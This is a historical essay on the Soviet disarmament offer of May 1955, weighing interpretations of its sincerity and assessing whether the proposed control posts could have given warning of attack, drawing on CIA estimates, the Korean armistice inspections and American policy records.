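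Macmillan's first answer is much better than his second. The 10 May text did provide for permanent inspectors, so it is wrong to say that Moscow had never proposed control. But the list of sites was unsettled, so it was fair to ask whether the control was adequate. In a 1956 statement that Nogee quotes, Stassen applied the same reasoning to the ceilings. The West had suggested those numbers on certain conditions, and Moscow had accepted the numbers but rejected the conditions, so in Stassen's view the Soviet Union "has not moved to meet the United States in any real sense".

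The dispute over inspection counts heavily against the strong claim that the West missed a treaty that was within reach. Bloomfield and his co-authors, who are much more cautious about Soviet motives than Noel-Baker, accept the weaker claim that the West missed a chance to find out how far Moscow would go. They write that after 10 May the West explored neither the possibilities nor the ambiguities of the plan, so nobody ever fully assessed Soviet policy.

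### A move against NATO and German rearmament

Those who see the offer as propaganda begin their case with Germany. In his Warsaw speech, Bulganin called for "all steps" to prevent the revival of German militarism and for an extensive struggle against carrying out the Paris agreements on West German rearmament. The New Republic quoted the speech and, although it favoured negotiation, assumed that breaking up the Western defences was still one of Moscow's main aims.

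In May 1955 the new German army existed only in plans. To build it, Western governments needed money from their parliaments and at least some patience from their voters. A hopeful disarmament negotiation would make both harder to obtain, even if it never produced a treaty. The clauses on the military freeze, foreign troops in Germany and overseas bases also support this reading. On this view, Moscow stood to gain as soon as Western publics began to discuss the plan, whether or not their governments accepted it, so the generous terms are not evidence of whether Moscow would have carried them out.

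The New Republic wrote that London and Washington feared faith in negotiation would make the public less willing to bear the costs of defence. It also described a harder school of opinion, which held that Soviet leaders could be sincere only about their struggle against the non-communist world. On that view, any negotiation would recognise the Soviet state as legitimate and relieve the pressure on it.

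The Soviet press gives this reading some support. Bloomfield and colleagues say that Soviet writers in 1955 sorted American leaders into two camps. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, Vice-President Nixon and the Pentagon were "madmen", while Adlai Stevenson and Senators George and Mansfield took a more "sober" approach. Eisenhower was in neither camp. The aim was to strengthen the sober camp and deprive the other of its arguments. Bloomfield and colleagues list results Moscow could hope for from this policy, including weaker support for American bases, less willingness to use nuclear weapons, less enthusiasm for an arms race and a West Germany without nuclear arms. Moscow could pursue all of these without signing anything. Khrushchev told the Central Committee in July 1955 that the proposals gave Moscow a chance to take the initiative. One would expect a propagandist to say this, though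 a leader making an honest offer could have said it too.

Nogee offers the most developed version of the argument. He wanted to explain why the two sides in the negotiations since 1946 often appeared to narrow their differences but never reached agreement. He argued that every plan combined proposals of wide popular appeal with at least one feature, which he called the "joker", that the other side could not possibly accept. The joker forced the other side to reject the whole plan, and the proposer could then accuse that side of opposing disarmament altogether. The proposer could safely make concessions on the remaining points because it would not have to carry them out. When a joker was no longer useful, the proposer replaced it with another. Nogee later expanded the argument into a book with John Spanier, *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962).

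Nogee identified the clause on foreign bases as the joker in the 10 May plan. Moscow accepted the Western ceilings on armies on condition that every base on foreign soil be closed. Nogee read that as a demand to dissolve NATO and SEATO, the American-backed alliance in Southeast Asia, which no Western government would agree to while the conflicts behind those alliances remained unsettled. His argument explains why Moscow conceded so much at once on a point it had defended since 1948, a question the missed-opportunity reading tends to pass over.

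Bulganin's revised plan in July fits the pattern fairly well. He dropped the demand to close bases, the political declaration and the two-year timetable. But he added a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 men for the forces of smaller states, when NATO was counting on half a million West Germans. A reader who already believes in jokers will conclude that Moscow had replaced one with another. The same changes could also be ordinary bargaining, in which a government gives up its least acceptable demands and keeps the ones it cares about most. Nogee himself allowed that some jokers may have been bargaining points and that others may have come from unresolved disputes inside a government. An outsider cannot tell a joker from a bargaining point until the other side offers something in return for it, and the West made no such offer for the bases.

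Nogee found jokers in American proposals too. One was the requirement in the American plan of 1946 that the great powers give up their veto over punishing violators. Another came in the test ban talks of 1957. Moscow agreed that June to international supervision of a test ban, with control posts on its own territory, and the United States then made a ban conditional on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons. Nogee thought the pattern was clearer in Soviet proposals because Moscow was more strongly opposed to disarmament under control. Still, if both sides regularly planted unacceptable clauses, such a clause is weak evidence of either side's motives.

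Soviet propaganda after May also fits this reading poorly. Western governments had backed away from their own proposals, and a Soviet campaign to expose them would have been easy. Soviet diplomats attacked them for it in the conference rooms, and Khrushchev complained about it at the party congress in February 1956, but the mass media said remarkably little. According to Clemens and Griffiths, the journal of the Cominform, the organisation through which Moscow coordinated European communist parties, hardly mentioned the American reservation of September until the last weeks of the year. At a meeting of the Soviet-backed World Peace Council in Helsinki in June, many speakers regretted that the West still knew too little about the new proposals.

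The plan was also poorly suited to a mass campaign. In January the World Peace Council had begun collecting signatures against preparations for nuclear war, and it had always demanded an outright ban on the bomb. Four months later the Soviet government announced that inspectors could not reliably enforce such a ban. Soviet agitation against German rearmament also weakened after May, when it should have grown if the plan had been meant mainly to oppose rearmament. This evidence counts against reading the plan as crude mass propaganda, but much less against reading it as a subtler effort to influence politicians and officials. Clemens and Griffiths explain the silence as part of such an effort, since loud accusations would have alienated the moderates Moscow hoped to win over.

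### A limited offer that served Soviet interests

The first two accounts treat the plan as a single offer that Moscow either meant or did not mean. Bloomfield and colleagues instead asked what Moscow stood to gain or lose from each part. They acknowledged that they could not interview Soviet participants and called the evidence derivative and circumstantial. They also defined "sincerity" narrowly, as a serious intent to negotiate on a particular measure, so a government could be sincere and still keep all its international ambitions.

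Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that Moscow wanted the whole programme, and concluded that comprehensive disarmament did not reflect a vital Soviet interest. Abolishing nuclear weapons by the end of 1957 would have removed the basis of Western deterrence, but nuclear weapons were also the field in which Soviet leaders expected to overtake the United States. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and employment in its research institutes rose by 23 per cent between July 1955 and December 1956, which suggests a crash programme. Because inspection and force ratios were unsettled, nobody could have calculated which side disarmament would favour.

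Bloomfield and colleagues viewed the control posts differently. Observers at the American bomber bases around the Soviet Union could have eased Soviet fears of a first strike, and posts in West Germany would have made it harder for a rearmed German army to prepare an offensive. Moscow hardly needed foreign observers to learn that an open Western society was mobilising, so they suspect that it also wanted to ease Western fears of an attack by the Soviet army. A less frightened West would presumably spend less on arms.

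The posts might also have divided the allies. Washington had military reasons to like them, but Bonn had reason to object because they would have hardened the division of Europe and restricted West Germany's freedom of action. The limited-offer reading can therefore explain much of what the propaganda reading explains. Moscow could have wanted to split the alliance with a measure it was also willing to carry out, and a genuine offer would have done so more effectively.

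The offer appeared to require little of the Soviet Union. Observers at a rail junction or a port would not have entered weapons factories, and the sites on the Soviet list did not include missile launching stations. Western critics objected that the posts would therefore miss the most dangerous future threat. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that an important part of the Soviet military still did not believe a missile attack would come without a build-up of conventional forces. Officers who thought this way would have considered posts at ports and junctions useful.

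This reading also explains what Moscow refused. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, Moscow would not accept partial measures that weakened its own bloc more than NATO, or inspection that went beyond the disarmament immediately planned. It also wanted a fixed timetable for any staged disarmament, so that the West could not stop halfway once it had the intelligence it needed. Open Skies did not meet these conditions, because aerial photography would have given the West far more new information than it gave Moscow, and Washington had attached no disarmament to the plan. Bloomfield and colleagues write that if the West had agreed to measures such as control posts, "Moscow perhaps would have stood behind its proposals".

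The "perhaps" is important because the posts did not pass all of these tests either. On their own, they too were inspection without disarmament. In December 1955 the General Assembly voted to give priority to confidence-building measures, naming both Open Skies and Bulganin's control posts. The Soviet Union and its allies cast the only seven votes against. Nogee reports that Moscow objected that the resolution called for control but no disarmament. The vote suggests that in 1955 Moscow still wanted something more in return for the posts, but it does not prove that Moscow would have refused the posts alone, because the resolution tied them to Open Skies.

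The airfields raise another difficulty. In the spring and summer of 1955 the Soviet air force flew nearly every modern bomber it had over Moscow to make a small fleet look like a large one. The deception worked, and on 13 May, three days after the proposal, the US Defense Department announced that the sightings had given it a new basis for estimating Soviet bomber production. Inspectors stationed at bomber bases could have counted the aircraft and exposed the deception. Either Moscow intended to keep such bases off the list, which the vague text would have allowed, or it did not expect inspectors to arrive soon. Bloomfield and colleagues draw the second conclusion about the disarmament programme as a whole, but they do not consider what it implies for the posts, the part of the offer they find most credible.

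They were also writing in 1965, which both helped and hindered them. By then the superpowers had signed a partial test ban and set up a hot line, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that these agreements had their origins in 1954–56. Anyone looking for those origins will notice the test ban and control posts in the 10 May plan and pay less attention to the clauses that led nowhere.

Later historians have generally given Khrushchev more credit for wanting to reduce the military side of the Cold War, though not for altruistic reasons. Vojtech Mastny, in a chapter for *The Cambridge History of the Cold War* (2010), argues that Khrushchev was interested in disarmament because he believed the Soviet Union could safely rely less on military power and would benefit if the contest became less military. This self-interest extended beyond the control posts and could have supported substantial cuts.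 *British Attitudes towards the Soviet Union, 1951-1956* (Swann, 1994) finds that British officials at the time associated Khrushchev's rise with a new emphasis in Moscow on avoiding a global war.

Evangelista argues that Soviet moderates avoided talk of foreign threats, citing Vladislav Zubok, a Russian historian who in 1988 presented a paper on the road to these negotiations. Stalin had used such threats to justify repression at home, which the moderates were trying to undo. To persuade their domestic critics, advocates of arms control therefore had to argue that the Soviet Union was strong enough to negotiate, even when it was weak. If this is right, the bomber flights and confident speeches of 1955 are poor evidence that Moscow felt too secure to want an agreement.

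### Whether a settlement was near at all

Historians who have studied the British and American archives dispute the idea that 1955 was the best chance for disarmament in the Cold War. They argue that the two sides never came close to a settlement, because the Western governments at least hesitated to commit to any actual disarmament. Some apparent Western flexibility had other purposes, and British officials planned one of their initiatives that winter as a test of Soviet sincerity.

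This finding is about the West, but it fits more than one view of Moscow. If the Soviet offer was serious, Western reluctance explains why it failed. If the offer was propaganda, Moscow may have guessed that the West would refuse, so that it could be generous at little risk. Bloomfield and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that Moscow took a more reasonable position out of real concern about nuclear war, but "without great expectations for agreement".

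The finding also covers less of the plan than it first appears to. The historians who make it define disarmament as reducing or abolishing weapons, and they distinguish it from arms control, which restrains how states test, deploy or use them. Control posts and a test ban belong to arms control. Western governments might still have discussed the posts even if they would never have carried out the programme for 1956 and 1957. The archival finding therefore does little to weaken the limited-offer reading.

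Evangelista's position shows that much of the dispute is about what "close" means. He too concludes from American documents that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time, and he therefore argues that the talks were a case of Deadlock, a game in which at least one side prefers continued arming to mutual restraint. Yet he also writes that the two sides were near agreement on the main terms. Both claims can be true, because the two sides' texts had come close together while at least one government did not want an agreement.

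The Soviet Union had, for example, accepted the Western range of 1 to 1.5 million men for the ceilings on armies, but the United States turned out to be unwilling to go that low. Nogee calculated that it needed at least 2 million men to staff its bases around the world. In 1956 Washington raised its figure to 2.5 million. A year later its delegation was willing to consider further cuts under suitable conditions, but not below 1.7 million, according to a document published by the U.S. State Department.

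Such reversals made some contemporaries suspicious of everyone involved. In a July 1957 Commons debate recorded in Hansard, one speaker wanted the General Assembly to ask whether the governments in the Subcommittee, both Eastern and Western, really wished to disarm or whether their proposals were "simply empty humbug".

### Four questions that divide the readings

The readings differ on four questions, and for each there is evidence beyond the text of the offer:

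- Would the posts have worked? If observers at ports and junctions could have given useful warning of an attack, there was something in the plan worth having even without the rest. If they could not, the limited-offer reading loses the idea of a bargain that served both sides, and Macmillan's complaint about inadequate control becomes much stronger.
- Did the West want a deal? Noel-Baker's case assumes that Western governments could have said yes. If they had no intention of disarming, they did not so much miss an opportunity as decline one, and it matters whether they would also have declined a smaller agreement on the posts alone.
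- Did Moscow want one? The propaganda reading requires that Soviet leaders would have found a way out if the West had accepted. The other two require that they would have carried out all or part of the plan, and their later offers and conduct provide some indication.
- Could anyone have found out at the time? Nogee's jokers and ordinary bargaining points looked the same in May 1955. A Western counter-offer might have separated them, but only if an insincere Soviet government would have answered it differently from a sincere one.

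## Could fixed posts have given warning of an attack?

Moscow's argument for control posts relied on how armies prepare for a large ground offensive. Such an offensive uses huge amounts of fuel, ammunition and spare parts, and tanks wear out if they drive a thousand kilometres to the front. Most of the supplies and tanks therefore have to go by rail or sea before the fighting starts. There are few main railway lines and large ports, so a small number of observers might notice a build-up days or weeks before an attack.

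American intelligence saw a similar threat. A week after the Soviet offer, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Soviet Courses of Action Through 1960* (1955) said the main Soviet offensive strength lay in large ground attacks on Western Europe, together with air attacks and a submarine campaign. It also listed long supply distances and inadequate roads and railways among the chief limits on Soviet forces.

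The railways would also have helped the observers, because Soviet track is wider than most of Europe's and freight going west had to change trains near the frontier. The CIA's *Railroad Transport Capabilities Between the Soviet Frontier and Western Europe*, which used information up to January 1953, counted 19 lines entering Eastern Europe from the east. Only 12 routes ran across to the West, and four of those carried very little through traffic. Observers at 19 crossings could therefore have watched every train that entered from the east, but not traffic on the roads or through the ports.

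### How long a build-up would have been visible

Suppose Soviet commanders wanted to bring 30 divisions from the Soviet Union to the front in Germany before attacking, and each division filled 50 trains with its men, vehicles, guns and initial supplies. Both are round numbers chosen for illustration. The movement would need 1,500 trains.

The CIA estimated that the routes across Eastern Europe could together carry 250 trains a day in each direction indefinitely, or about 21 per route. The stations where freight changed gauge could handle only 205 trains a day. The agency expected construction to raise the routes' short-term capacity to about 388 trains a day by 1955, and it thought the gauge-change stations would be easy to enlarge.

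| Trains a day available for the build-up | Days needed for 1,500 trains |
|---|---|
| 21 (one average route) | 71 |
| 103 (half the capacity of the gauge-change stations) | 15 |
| 205 (all of their capacity) | 7 |
| 388 (capacity expected by 1955, with enlarged stations) | 4 |

The second row is probably the most realistic for the early 1950s, because the same lines also had to carry supplies and civilian freight. On these assumptions, observers would have had one to two weeks to notice the movement. But fifteen divisions would take half as long to move, and the CIA put a margin of error of 25 per cent on its own capacity figures.

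A carefully prepared surge could have been much faster. The agency believed the railways could move about 936 trains in one day, up to a total of about 1,000, if all of them ran in the same direction. Each train would carry some 540 tons instead of the usual 900, so by weight the trains could move about 12 of the 30 divisions in little more than a day. But Soviet railwaymen would first have had to assemble the trains, and observers near the yards might have noticed that instead.

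Observers would also have needed to know what normal traffic looked like. Around the turn of 1954, the CIA obtained counts of freight through Frankfurt an der Oder, on East Germany's border with Poland. Westbound traffic stayed near 590 carloads a day, while eastbound traffic fell from 713 to fewer than 500. Evidently, traffic could change by 200 carloads a day with no war in prospect. If a troop train has 50 wagons, a division passing through in three days would add more than 800 carloads a day. An increase that large would have been hard to miss, though a battalion could easily have passed unnoticed.

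Some of the earliest evidence of a coming attack would have been trains going east. The CIA's *Probable Intelligence Warning of Soviet Attack on the US Through Mid-1958* (July 1955) predicted that about two weeks before an attack, the Soviet Union would begin moving large numbers of locomotives and wagons from East Germany to the Soviet border so they could bring up reinforcements and supplies. Observers at Frankfurt could have seen these trains leave before any extra division arrived.

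### What the posts would have added to existing intelligence

Western governments expected some warning even without posts. The table gives the CIA's estimates from July 1955.

| Form of attack | Warning expected in 1955 |
|---|---|
| Full-scale attack after general mobilisation | At least 30 days, possibly four to six months |
| Ground attack by forces already in place | About a week, ranging from a few hours to ten days |
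| Largest possible bomber attack, about 950 aircraft | 15 to 30 days of general warning, 18 to 24 hours of specific warning |
| Surprise attack by about 250 bombers | Little or no specific warning |

Fixed posts were best suited to observing general mobilisation, but that is also where they would have added the least. Western intelligence would have noticed anyway if the Soviet Union had called up reservists, converted factories and redeployed armies. However, the CIA expected a gap in intelligence from about 30 to 10 days before the attack, when the remaining preparations would be the ones that Soviet security could hide best and the West would start to lose sources inside the Soviet bloc. The troop trains in the example above would have been moving during those weeks. Observers with a treaty right to stay could have kept reporting after other sources stopped.

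Inspectors at fixed posts could not have told their governments whether an attack was coming. The CIA distinguished evidence that war was becoming more likely, or that Soviet forces were becoming readier, from evidence that Moscow intended to attack. It doubted that anyone could get conclusive evidence of intent without a source high in the Soviet command or exceptional luck. Full trains at a junction would have been evidence of readiness, but Moscow could have been preparing because it feared being attacked. The agency also warned that false alarms might lead officials to stop believing later warnings.

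Forces already in East Germany were a harder problem. The CIA thought these forces would need about 15 days to prepare, but how much of this would look unusual depended on the season. In April and in September and October, when units were travelling to or from their training areas or taking part in large manoeuvres, the warning time could fall to between a few hours and a few days. From May to August, when units were split between barracks and training grounds, it could be five to ten days.

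The importance of this weakness depended on Soviet war plans. According to the CIA, which later published documents on Warsaw Pact planning, Moscow revised its plan for Central Europe in the early 1960s and assigned the opening attack to forces already in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland. Under the previous plan, forces based in the western Soviet Union would also have joined the initial offensive. Posts on the frontier railways would therefore have given much better warning of an attack under the earlier plan than under the later one.

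### Bombers and missiles

Bombers need no build-up by rail if their fuel and weapons are already at their bases. But in 1955 the largest possible attack on the United States would have required months of visible work, because Soviet bombers would have had to refuel at forward airfields in the Arctic and the Far East. The CIA identified 11 such airfields that were available for a surprise attack. Observers living at these airfields could have reported unusual arrivals at once. The CIA feared that if it missed the flights to the airfields and had to rely on reconnaissance of the airfields, warning might fall to a few hours or almost to nothing.

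So posts at the right airfields would have been useful, but not for long. The CIA expected specific warning to fall to between 12 and 18 hours by 1958, because jet bombers would reach the forward bases faster and ground crews there could probably refuel and service them sooner. That estimate assumed that intelligence would notice the flights and understand their purpose, which would be much harder if flights to these bases became routine. More bombers could also leave directly from the Soviet interior, probably with no specific warning. Inspectors would then have needed posts at every bomber base, and an observer who saw a normal take-off could not have known where the aircraft was going.

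Fixed posts would have given even less warning of a missile attack. An intercontinental missile on a prepared launch site needs no runway and reaches its target in about half an hour. Western governments also did not know where to ask for posts. The CIA's *Soviet Guided Missile Capabilities and Probable Programs* (1955) acknowledged that in October 1954 the United States had "no firm intelligence on specific Soviet missile capabilities". Posts at ports and junctions might have revealed the construction of large launch sites, but they could not have warned of a launch.

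### How a post could fail

The simplest way to avoid detection by a fixed post is to send traffic around it. In *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities*, Harris and Ross (1955) studied the Soviet and East European railways for the US Air Force, which wanted to know how well bombing could stop them. They criticized specialists for treating the network as a set of separate through lines, when trains could often switch between lines. In one of their examples, a direct line between two towns carries 30 trains a day and a detour carries 10. If bombs close the direct line, the detour might carry 15 to 18, because the terminals at both ends can handle 40.

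Detours would have been a problem for inspectors, as they were for bombers. A post on the direct line would miss the 15 to 18 trains on the detour, enough to move a division roughly every three days on the assumptions used above. Negotiators could largely solve this by placing the posts so that every route from east to west passed at least one of them, and by letting inspectors add posts when new lines opened. These terms mattered because the East European railways had laid hundreds of kilometres of new track since the war and built bypasses around many congested towns.

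Closed wagons would have been a smaller problem for warning than for arms control, because an observer could count 200 extra trains without looking inside each one. To learn whether the trains carried tanks or tractors, inspectors would have needed the right to open any wagons they chose and read the original shipping papers. Even these rights would not have reliably revealed a nuclear bomb, which fits in one lorry or wagon and can travel by a minor road.

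More posts at junctions would not have helped warn of an attack by forces already near the front. Inspectors would have had to live near barracks, fuel stores and ammunition depots, and governments would have had to announce manoeuvres in advance. Even then, an army could have turned an announced exercise into an attack, so fully solving the problem would also have required limits on how many troops each side kept near the front.

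Slow reporting would have been easier to fix. The CIA expected signs of last-minute preparation in the final five to ten days before an attack, but doubted that its own staff could process them and pass them on in time. An inspector who had to send reports through the host government's telephone exchange, or clear them with colleagues from the other side, would have been slower still. The teams would have needed their own radios and codes, and each member would have needed the right to report separately. A fixed schedule of messages would also have helped, because a missed message would itself have been cause for alarm.

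No wording in an agreement could have stopped a host government from locking inspectors in their hotel or expelling them. But if inspectors normally moved freely, a sudden restriction would be a warning, and probably a clearer one than extra trains. This works only if restrictions are rare, because obstruction on the eve of an attack would not stand out if the government obstructed inspectors every week.

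### The inspection teams in Korea

Both sides had recently had a bad experience with fixed inspection posts. The Korean armistice of 27 July 1953 tried to freeze each side's military strength. Jonsson (2006), in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*, explains that each side could replace soldiers man for man, with no more than 35,000 arriving in any month, and worn-out weapons piece for piece with the same type. All replacements had to enter through five ports of entry in the North and five in the South, some of which were railway stations or airports.

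A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission ran the inspections. The UN Command, the American-led force in the South, nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Koreans and Chinese nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. Ten teams lived at the ports, and ten mobile teams were to investigate reported violations elsewhere. Each team had four officers, two from each pair of countries. Sweden sent 75 people at first, Switzerland 96, and Poland and Czechoslovakia 300 each, or about 770 in total for the ten fixed posts and the mobile teams. At the same ratio, posts at the 19 railway crossings into Eastern Europe would have needed nearly 1,500 people.

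The choice of places made much of the system in the North ineffective. Sweden's delegate, Sohlman, told the General Assembly's First Committee on 2 December 1954 that three of the five northern ports were inactive (United Nations, *First Committee, 738th Meeting*, 1954). Traffic came only through the two ports on the Chinese frontier, while four railways crossed the same frontier at points where the armistice allowed no permanent team. In the South, the five ports handled most imports. Nutting, the British delegate in May 1955, spoke next, and Malik, the Soviet delegate, spoke later in the meeting, so both had an opportunity to hear how a government could route traffic around fixed posts.

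Even at the active ports, the inspectors saw what their hosts had prepared. According to Jonsson, teams in the North had to give two hours' notice and could not examine original documents. At Manpo they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the North Korean declaration exactly. Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, visited Sinuiju in November 1953 with a party of about 30 and found boxes of apples at one station and scrap metal at another. A Swiss letter of July 1954 in Dodis' *Schweiz. Delegation in der Neutralen Kommission für die Überwachung des Waffenstillstandes* (a file list from the Swiss diplomatic archive) described the work in the North as bordering on a farce.

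The mobile teams should have filled these gaps, but the commission had four members and no way to break a tie. In October 1953 the UN Command asked for an inspection of the airfield at Uiju because it had intelligence that North Korea had smuggled in jet fighters in crates. The Polish and Czechoslovak members first refused and then delayed. When a team finally arrived, it found no crates, and the base commander refused to show the flight records that might have shown when the aircraft arrived. The Poles and Czechoslovaks wanted to report that the jets had been there since the war. The Swedes and Swiss would not sign, so the commission reported nothing.

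Meanwhile the North Korean air force grew, according to US intelligence estimates in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1955-1956* (Condit, 1998), an official American history. At the armistice North Korea had about 340 aircraft, all based in Manchuria. By the end of 1954 it had 450, including 220 jets, all based in North Korea. It had also added some 10,000 artillery pieces and mortars. Only one mobile team had visited the North by then.

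The South also restricted inspectors, which American accounts tend to leave out. From April 1954 the teams there no longer saw original documents and had to apply before inspecting troop rotations. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, regarded the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors as spies, and the American commander confined teams partly to protect them from mobs. *Tätigkeit der schweizerischen Delegation in der Neutralen Überwachungskommission in Korea, Februar-September 1956* (Real, 2023), the final report of the Swiss delegation's head, describes severe restrictions on the southern side that had almost stopped inspection at the ports. The UN Command proposed that inspectors observe from a helicopter instead of checking on the ground.

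### The cutback and removal of the teams

On 3 May 1955, a week before the Soviet offer, the commission proposed reducing the ports from five to three on each side. The six remaining teams would have members from two countries instead of four, according to a letter in Dodis (1955). The American commander, General Lyman Lemnitzer, wanted to abolish the commission. Condit records that Eisenhower discussed the problem at the White House on 11 May, the day after Malik presented his plan in London. The president said there had to be some way out of a situation in which the communists violated the armistice while the United States continued to observe it.

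The State and Defense Departments argued about the method for months. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, feared that accepting a smaller commission would imply that the commission had done its job. In August the two departments agreed to accept the reduction as a temporary measure, and from September only six fixed teams remained. On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it was suspending the inspection clauses in South Korea. On the evening of 8 June it told the commission to withdraw the southern teams the next day. The commission met after midnight and recalled its teams from both sides.

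The UN Command blamed northern violations and Polish and Czechoslovak obstruction. It pointed out that it had filed 1,969 reports on combat material while the North had filed 162, none mentioning aircraft. But it also wanted to bring in newer weapons. Jonsson cites the South Korean scholar Kim Bo-Young, who argues that the suspension prepared the way for modern arms, including missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. In June 1957 the UN Command suspended the ban on new weapons too. The teams therefore left both because they could not verify the armistice and because the UN Command no longer wanted to keep all of its terms.

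### What the Korean experience proved

Korea was strong evidence against posts that a host government could bypass and against inspectors who could act only by agreement between the two camps. Grafström thought effective control would have needed around a hundred sites on both sides instead of five. In June 1956 the New Zealand editorial *Arms Inspection In Korea* (Papers Past) said the failure had been obvious for more than two years.

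The Korean teams' experience was weaker evidence about warning of an attack. They had to catch a slow increase in weapons, where a few dozen crated aircraft over several months made a difference. Observers at the posts Moscow offered would have had to notice a large army moving within days or weeks, which is much harder to disguise. Still, if the posts in Eastern Europe had covered the wrong railways, observers could have missed an army as well.

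American officials mainly concluded that they should not rely on neutrals. On 26 May 1955, sixteen days after the Soviet offer, Stassen presented his disarmament plan to the National Security Council. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that he wanted Americans and Soviets to serve on the inspection bodies themselves, "thus rejecting any more Korean-type neutral commissions". Governments would also have to report troop movements, flights and submarine activity in advance, so that inspectors could treat any unreported movement as a sign of hostile intent. Eisenhower added that inspectors should be able to put radar stations in any country.

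Stassen objected here to the kind of commission that had run the Korean posts, not to fixed posts as such. The Soviet text had not settled who would serve at the posts, so American negotiators could have asked for American inspectors. Stassen's rule on advance notice would also have given those inspectors a much clearer standard than the "dangerous concentration" in the Soviet draft.

The strongest argument for the posts is that they offered permanent access to Soviet territory when the West had almost none. Western intelligence could already watch some railways in East Germany. The CIA's *Soviet Troop Trains* (1954), for example, lists troop trains passing through the station at Wittenberge. Observers inside the Soviet Union would have been new. After a few months at the gauge-change stations, they could have provided a count in place of an estimate with a 25 per cent margin of error, and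 learned what an ordinary week looked like.

Even Korea provided some support for this view. In April 1954 the State Department (1954) told Swedish and Swiss diplomats that their inspectors' presence in the North deterred worse violations and a return to war. American officials had reason to be polite, because both governments were threatening to leave. But the argument is plausible, because a government that must hide its preparations from resident inspectors has to move more slowly or use worse routes.

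The fixed posts the Soviets proposed would have been worth having in 1955 if they had covered all the main crossings and if American or other Western inspectors could have reported from them without a joint vote or the host government's permission. They might have added days of warning against a reinforced ground attack, and some hours against bombers if there had been posts at the bomber bases.

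## Were the Western governments ready to accept an agreement?

In the Subcommittee's closed meetings of 10 to 12 May, Moch, Wadsworth and Nutting all praised the Soviet plan. The British Foreign Office was more guarded in public. According to the Press, a spokesman said on 11 May that Moscow seemed to have taken several recent Western proposals into account. He added that the new suggestions called for "close study", particularly of whether international control would keep every state safe throughout the programme.

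A week later the Western majority adjourned the Subcommittee over Soviet protests, and it did not meet again until 29 August. On 6 July, Warbey asked in the Commons whether the government could yet state its policy on the offer. Nutting called the offer "an important step forward" and said that the Western governments were studying it in detail (Hansard, 1955). Warbey then asked him to deny press suggestions that the government had revised its policy now that agreement seemed possible. Officials in Washington were revising American policy, and had started months before the Soviet offer.

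### American doubts before the offer

On 4 January 1955, Secretary of State Dulles met officials from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission to discuss American aims for disarmament. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State* (1955) shows that they were far apart. Robert Bowie, Dulles's chief policy planner, said that the Defense Department's paper amounted to opposing any disarmament for the foreseeable future. Robert Anderson, the deputy secretary of defense, put the position more mildly. He wanted a control system that could not be evaded, and thought settling for less would be dangerous because the United States would probably keep an agreement more faithfully than the Soviet Union. He also worried that American industry would lose its ability to switch quickly to making arms, a change that a totalitarian state could make more easily.

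Major General Herbert Loper, who advised the Defense Department on atomic energy, argued that Moscow would accept adequate inspection only if its whole attitude to the outside world changed. He said such a change would be easier to recognise in other fields and listed several possible signs. One was agreement on an Austrian State Treaty, which the Soviet Union signed five days after its May offer. The treaty seems to have made little impression on the military leadership, though Moscow had not met Loper's other tests, such as agreement on a unified Germany. Condit reports that in late June the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, were still basing their advice on "the given condition of Soviet bad faith". A year earlier they had called it "most unrealistic" to expect any agreement with Moscow that did not seriously harm American security, according to the State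 Department's *Memorandum by the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Secretary of Defense* (1954).

Participants in the January meeting also discussed whether anyone could verify the abolition of nuclear weapons. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said nobody could ever be sure a country had eliminated them all. Loper explained that inspectors could not fully account for past production. He thought the United States endangered itself by continuing to say it wanted abolition, and he suggested a plan to reduce the number of weapons instead.

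One official asked whether the United States should design its plan to be unacceptable to Moscow, an idea he attributed to Loper's paper. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson rejected this and wanted a fair plan that both countries could accept. Strauss and Loper agreed that the effort should be honest. Dulles doubted that the United States could reach any disarmament agreement with a powerful country it did not trust, but he thought it had to keep trying, partly to keep its allies.

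Eisenhower had reached a similar view of abolition by 10 February, when the National Security Council, his main forum for foreign and military policy, discussed the subject. Earlier he had been willing to abolish nuclear weapons without cuts in conventional forces, because he expected the United States to win a long conventional war through its industrial strength. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that he would still have accepted such a deal "right this minute". But he was now convinced that nobody could devise a foolproof way to abolish the weapons and keep them abolished, so he again supported linking nuclear and conventional disarmament.

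The Council recommended appointing one person to review the whole policy, and Eisenhower gave Stassen the job in March. Until the review was finished, American delegates were to support the existing positions in public and avoid anything that might prejudice later proposals. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, expected the London talks to be largely "a cold war exercise". He thought they would be useful mainly for finding out whether Moscow had really conceded anything on inspection.

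The American delegation therefore co-sponsored the Western plan of 8 March, which ended with the elimination of nuclear weapons, a month after the president had concluded that no one could guarantee their elimination. The delegates openly warned the Subcommittee in March about gaps in the accounts of past production, but they kept abolition as a stated aim while their government was losing faith in it. The February instructions were still in force when the Soviet offer arrived, which probably explains why Wadsworth welcomed the offer but had nothing new to say in reply.

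The departments also disagreed about why they were negotiating. In January, according to Condit, the Defense Department argued that continuing the arms race was less risky than any agreement the United States could get. It still wanted the talks to continue because they would expose Soviet policy to allies and neutral countries and maintain American leadership among the allies. The State Department replied in February that disarmament with adequate safeguards would be safer than an unchecked arms race. It warned that once the Soviet Union could devastate the United States, an attack might begin through miscalculation or fear, and Washington might hesitate to defend places it did not consider vital. The department favoured small steps, perhaps starting with an end to the production of nuclear fuel, which would preserve the American lead in weapons.

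### Stassen's plan for a freeze

In his first report, presented on 26 May, Stassen left open whether Moscow was serious. He wrote that its plan was unacceptable as it stood in either case, because the control procedures were grossly inadequate.

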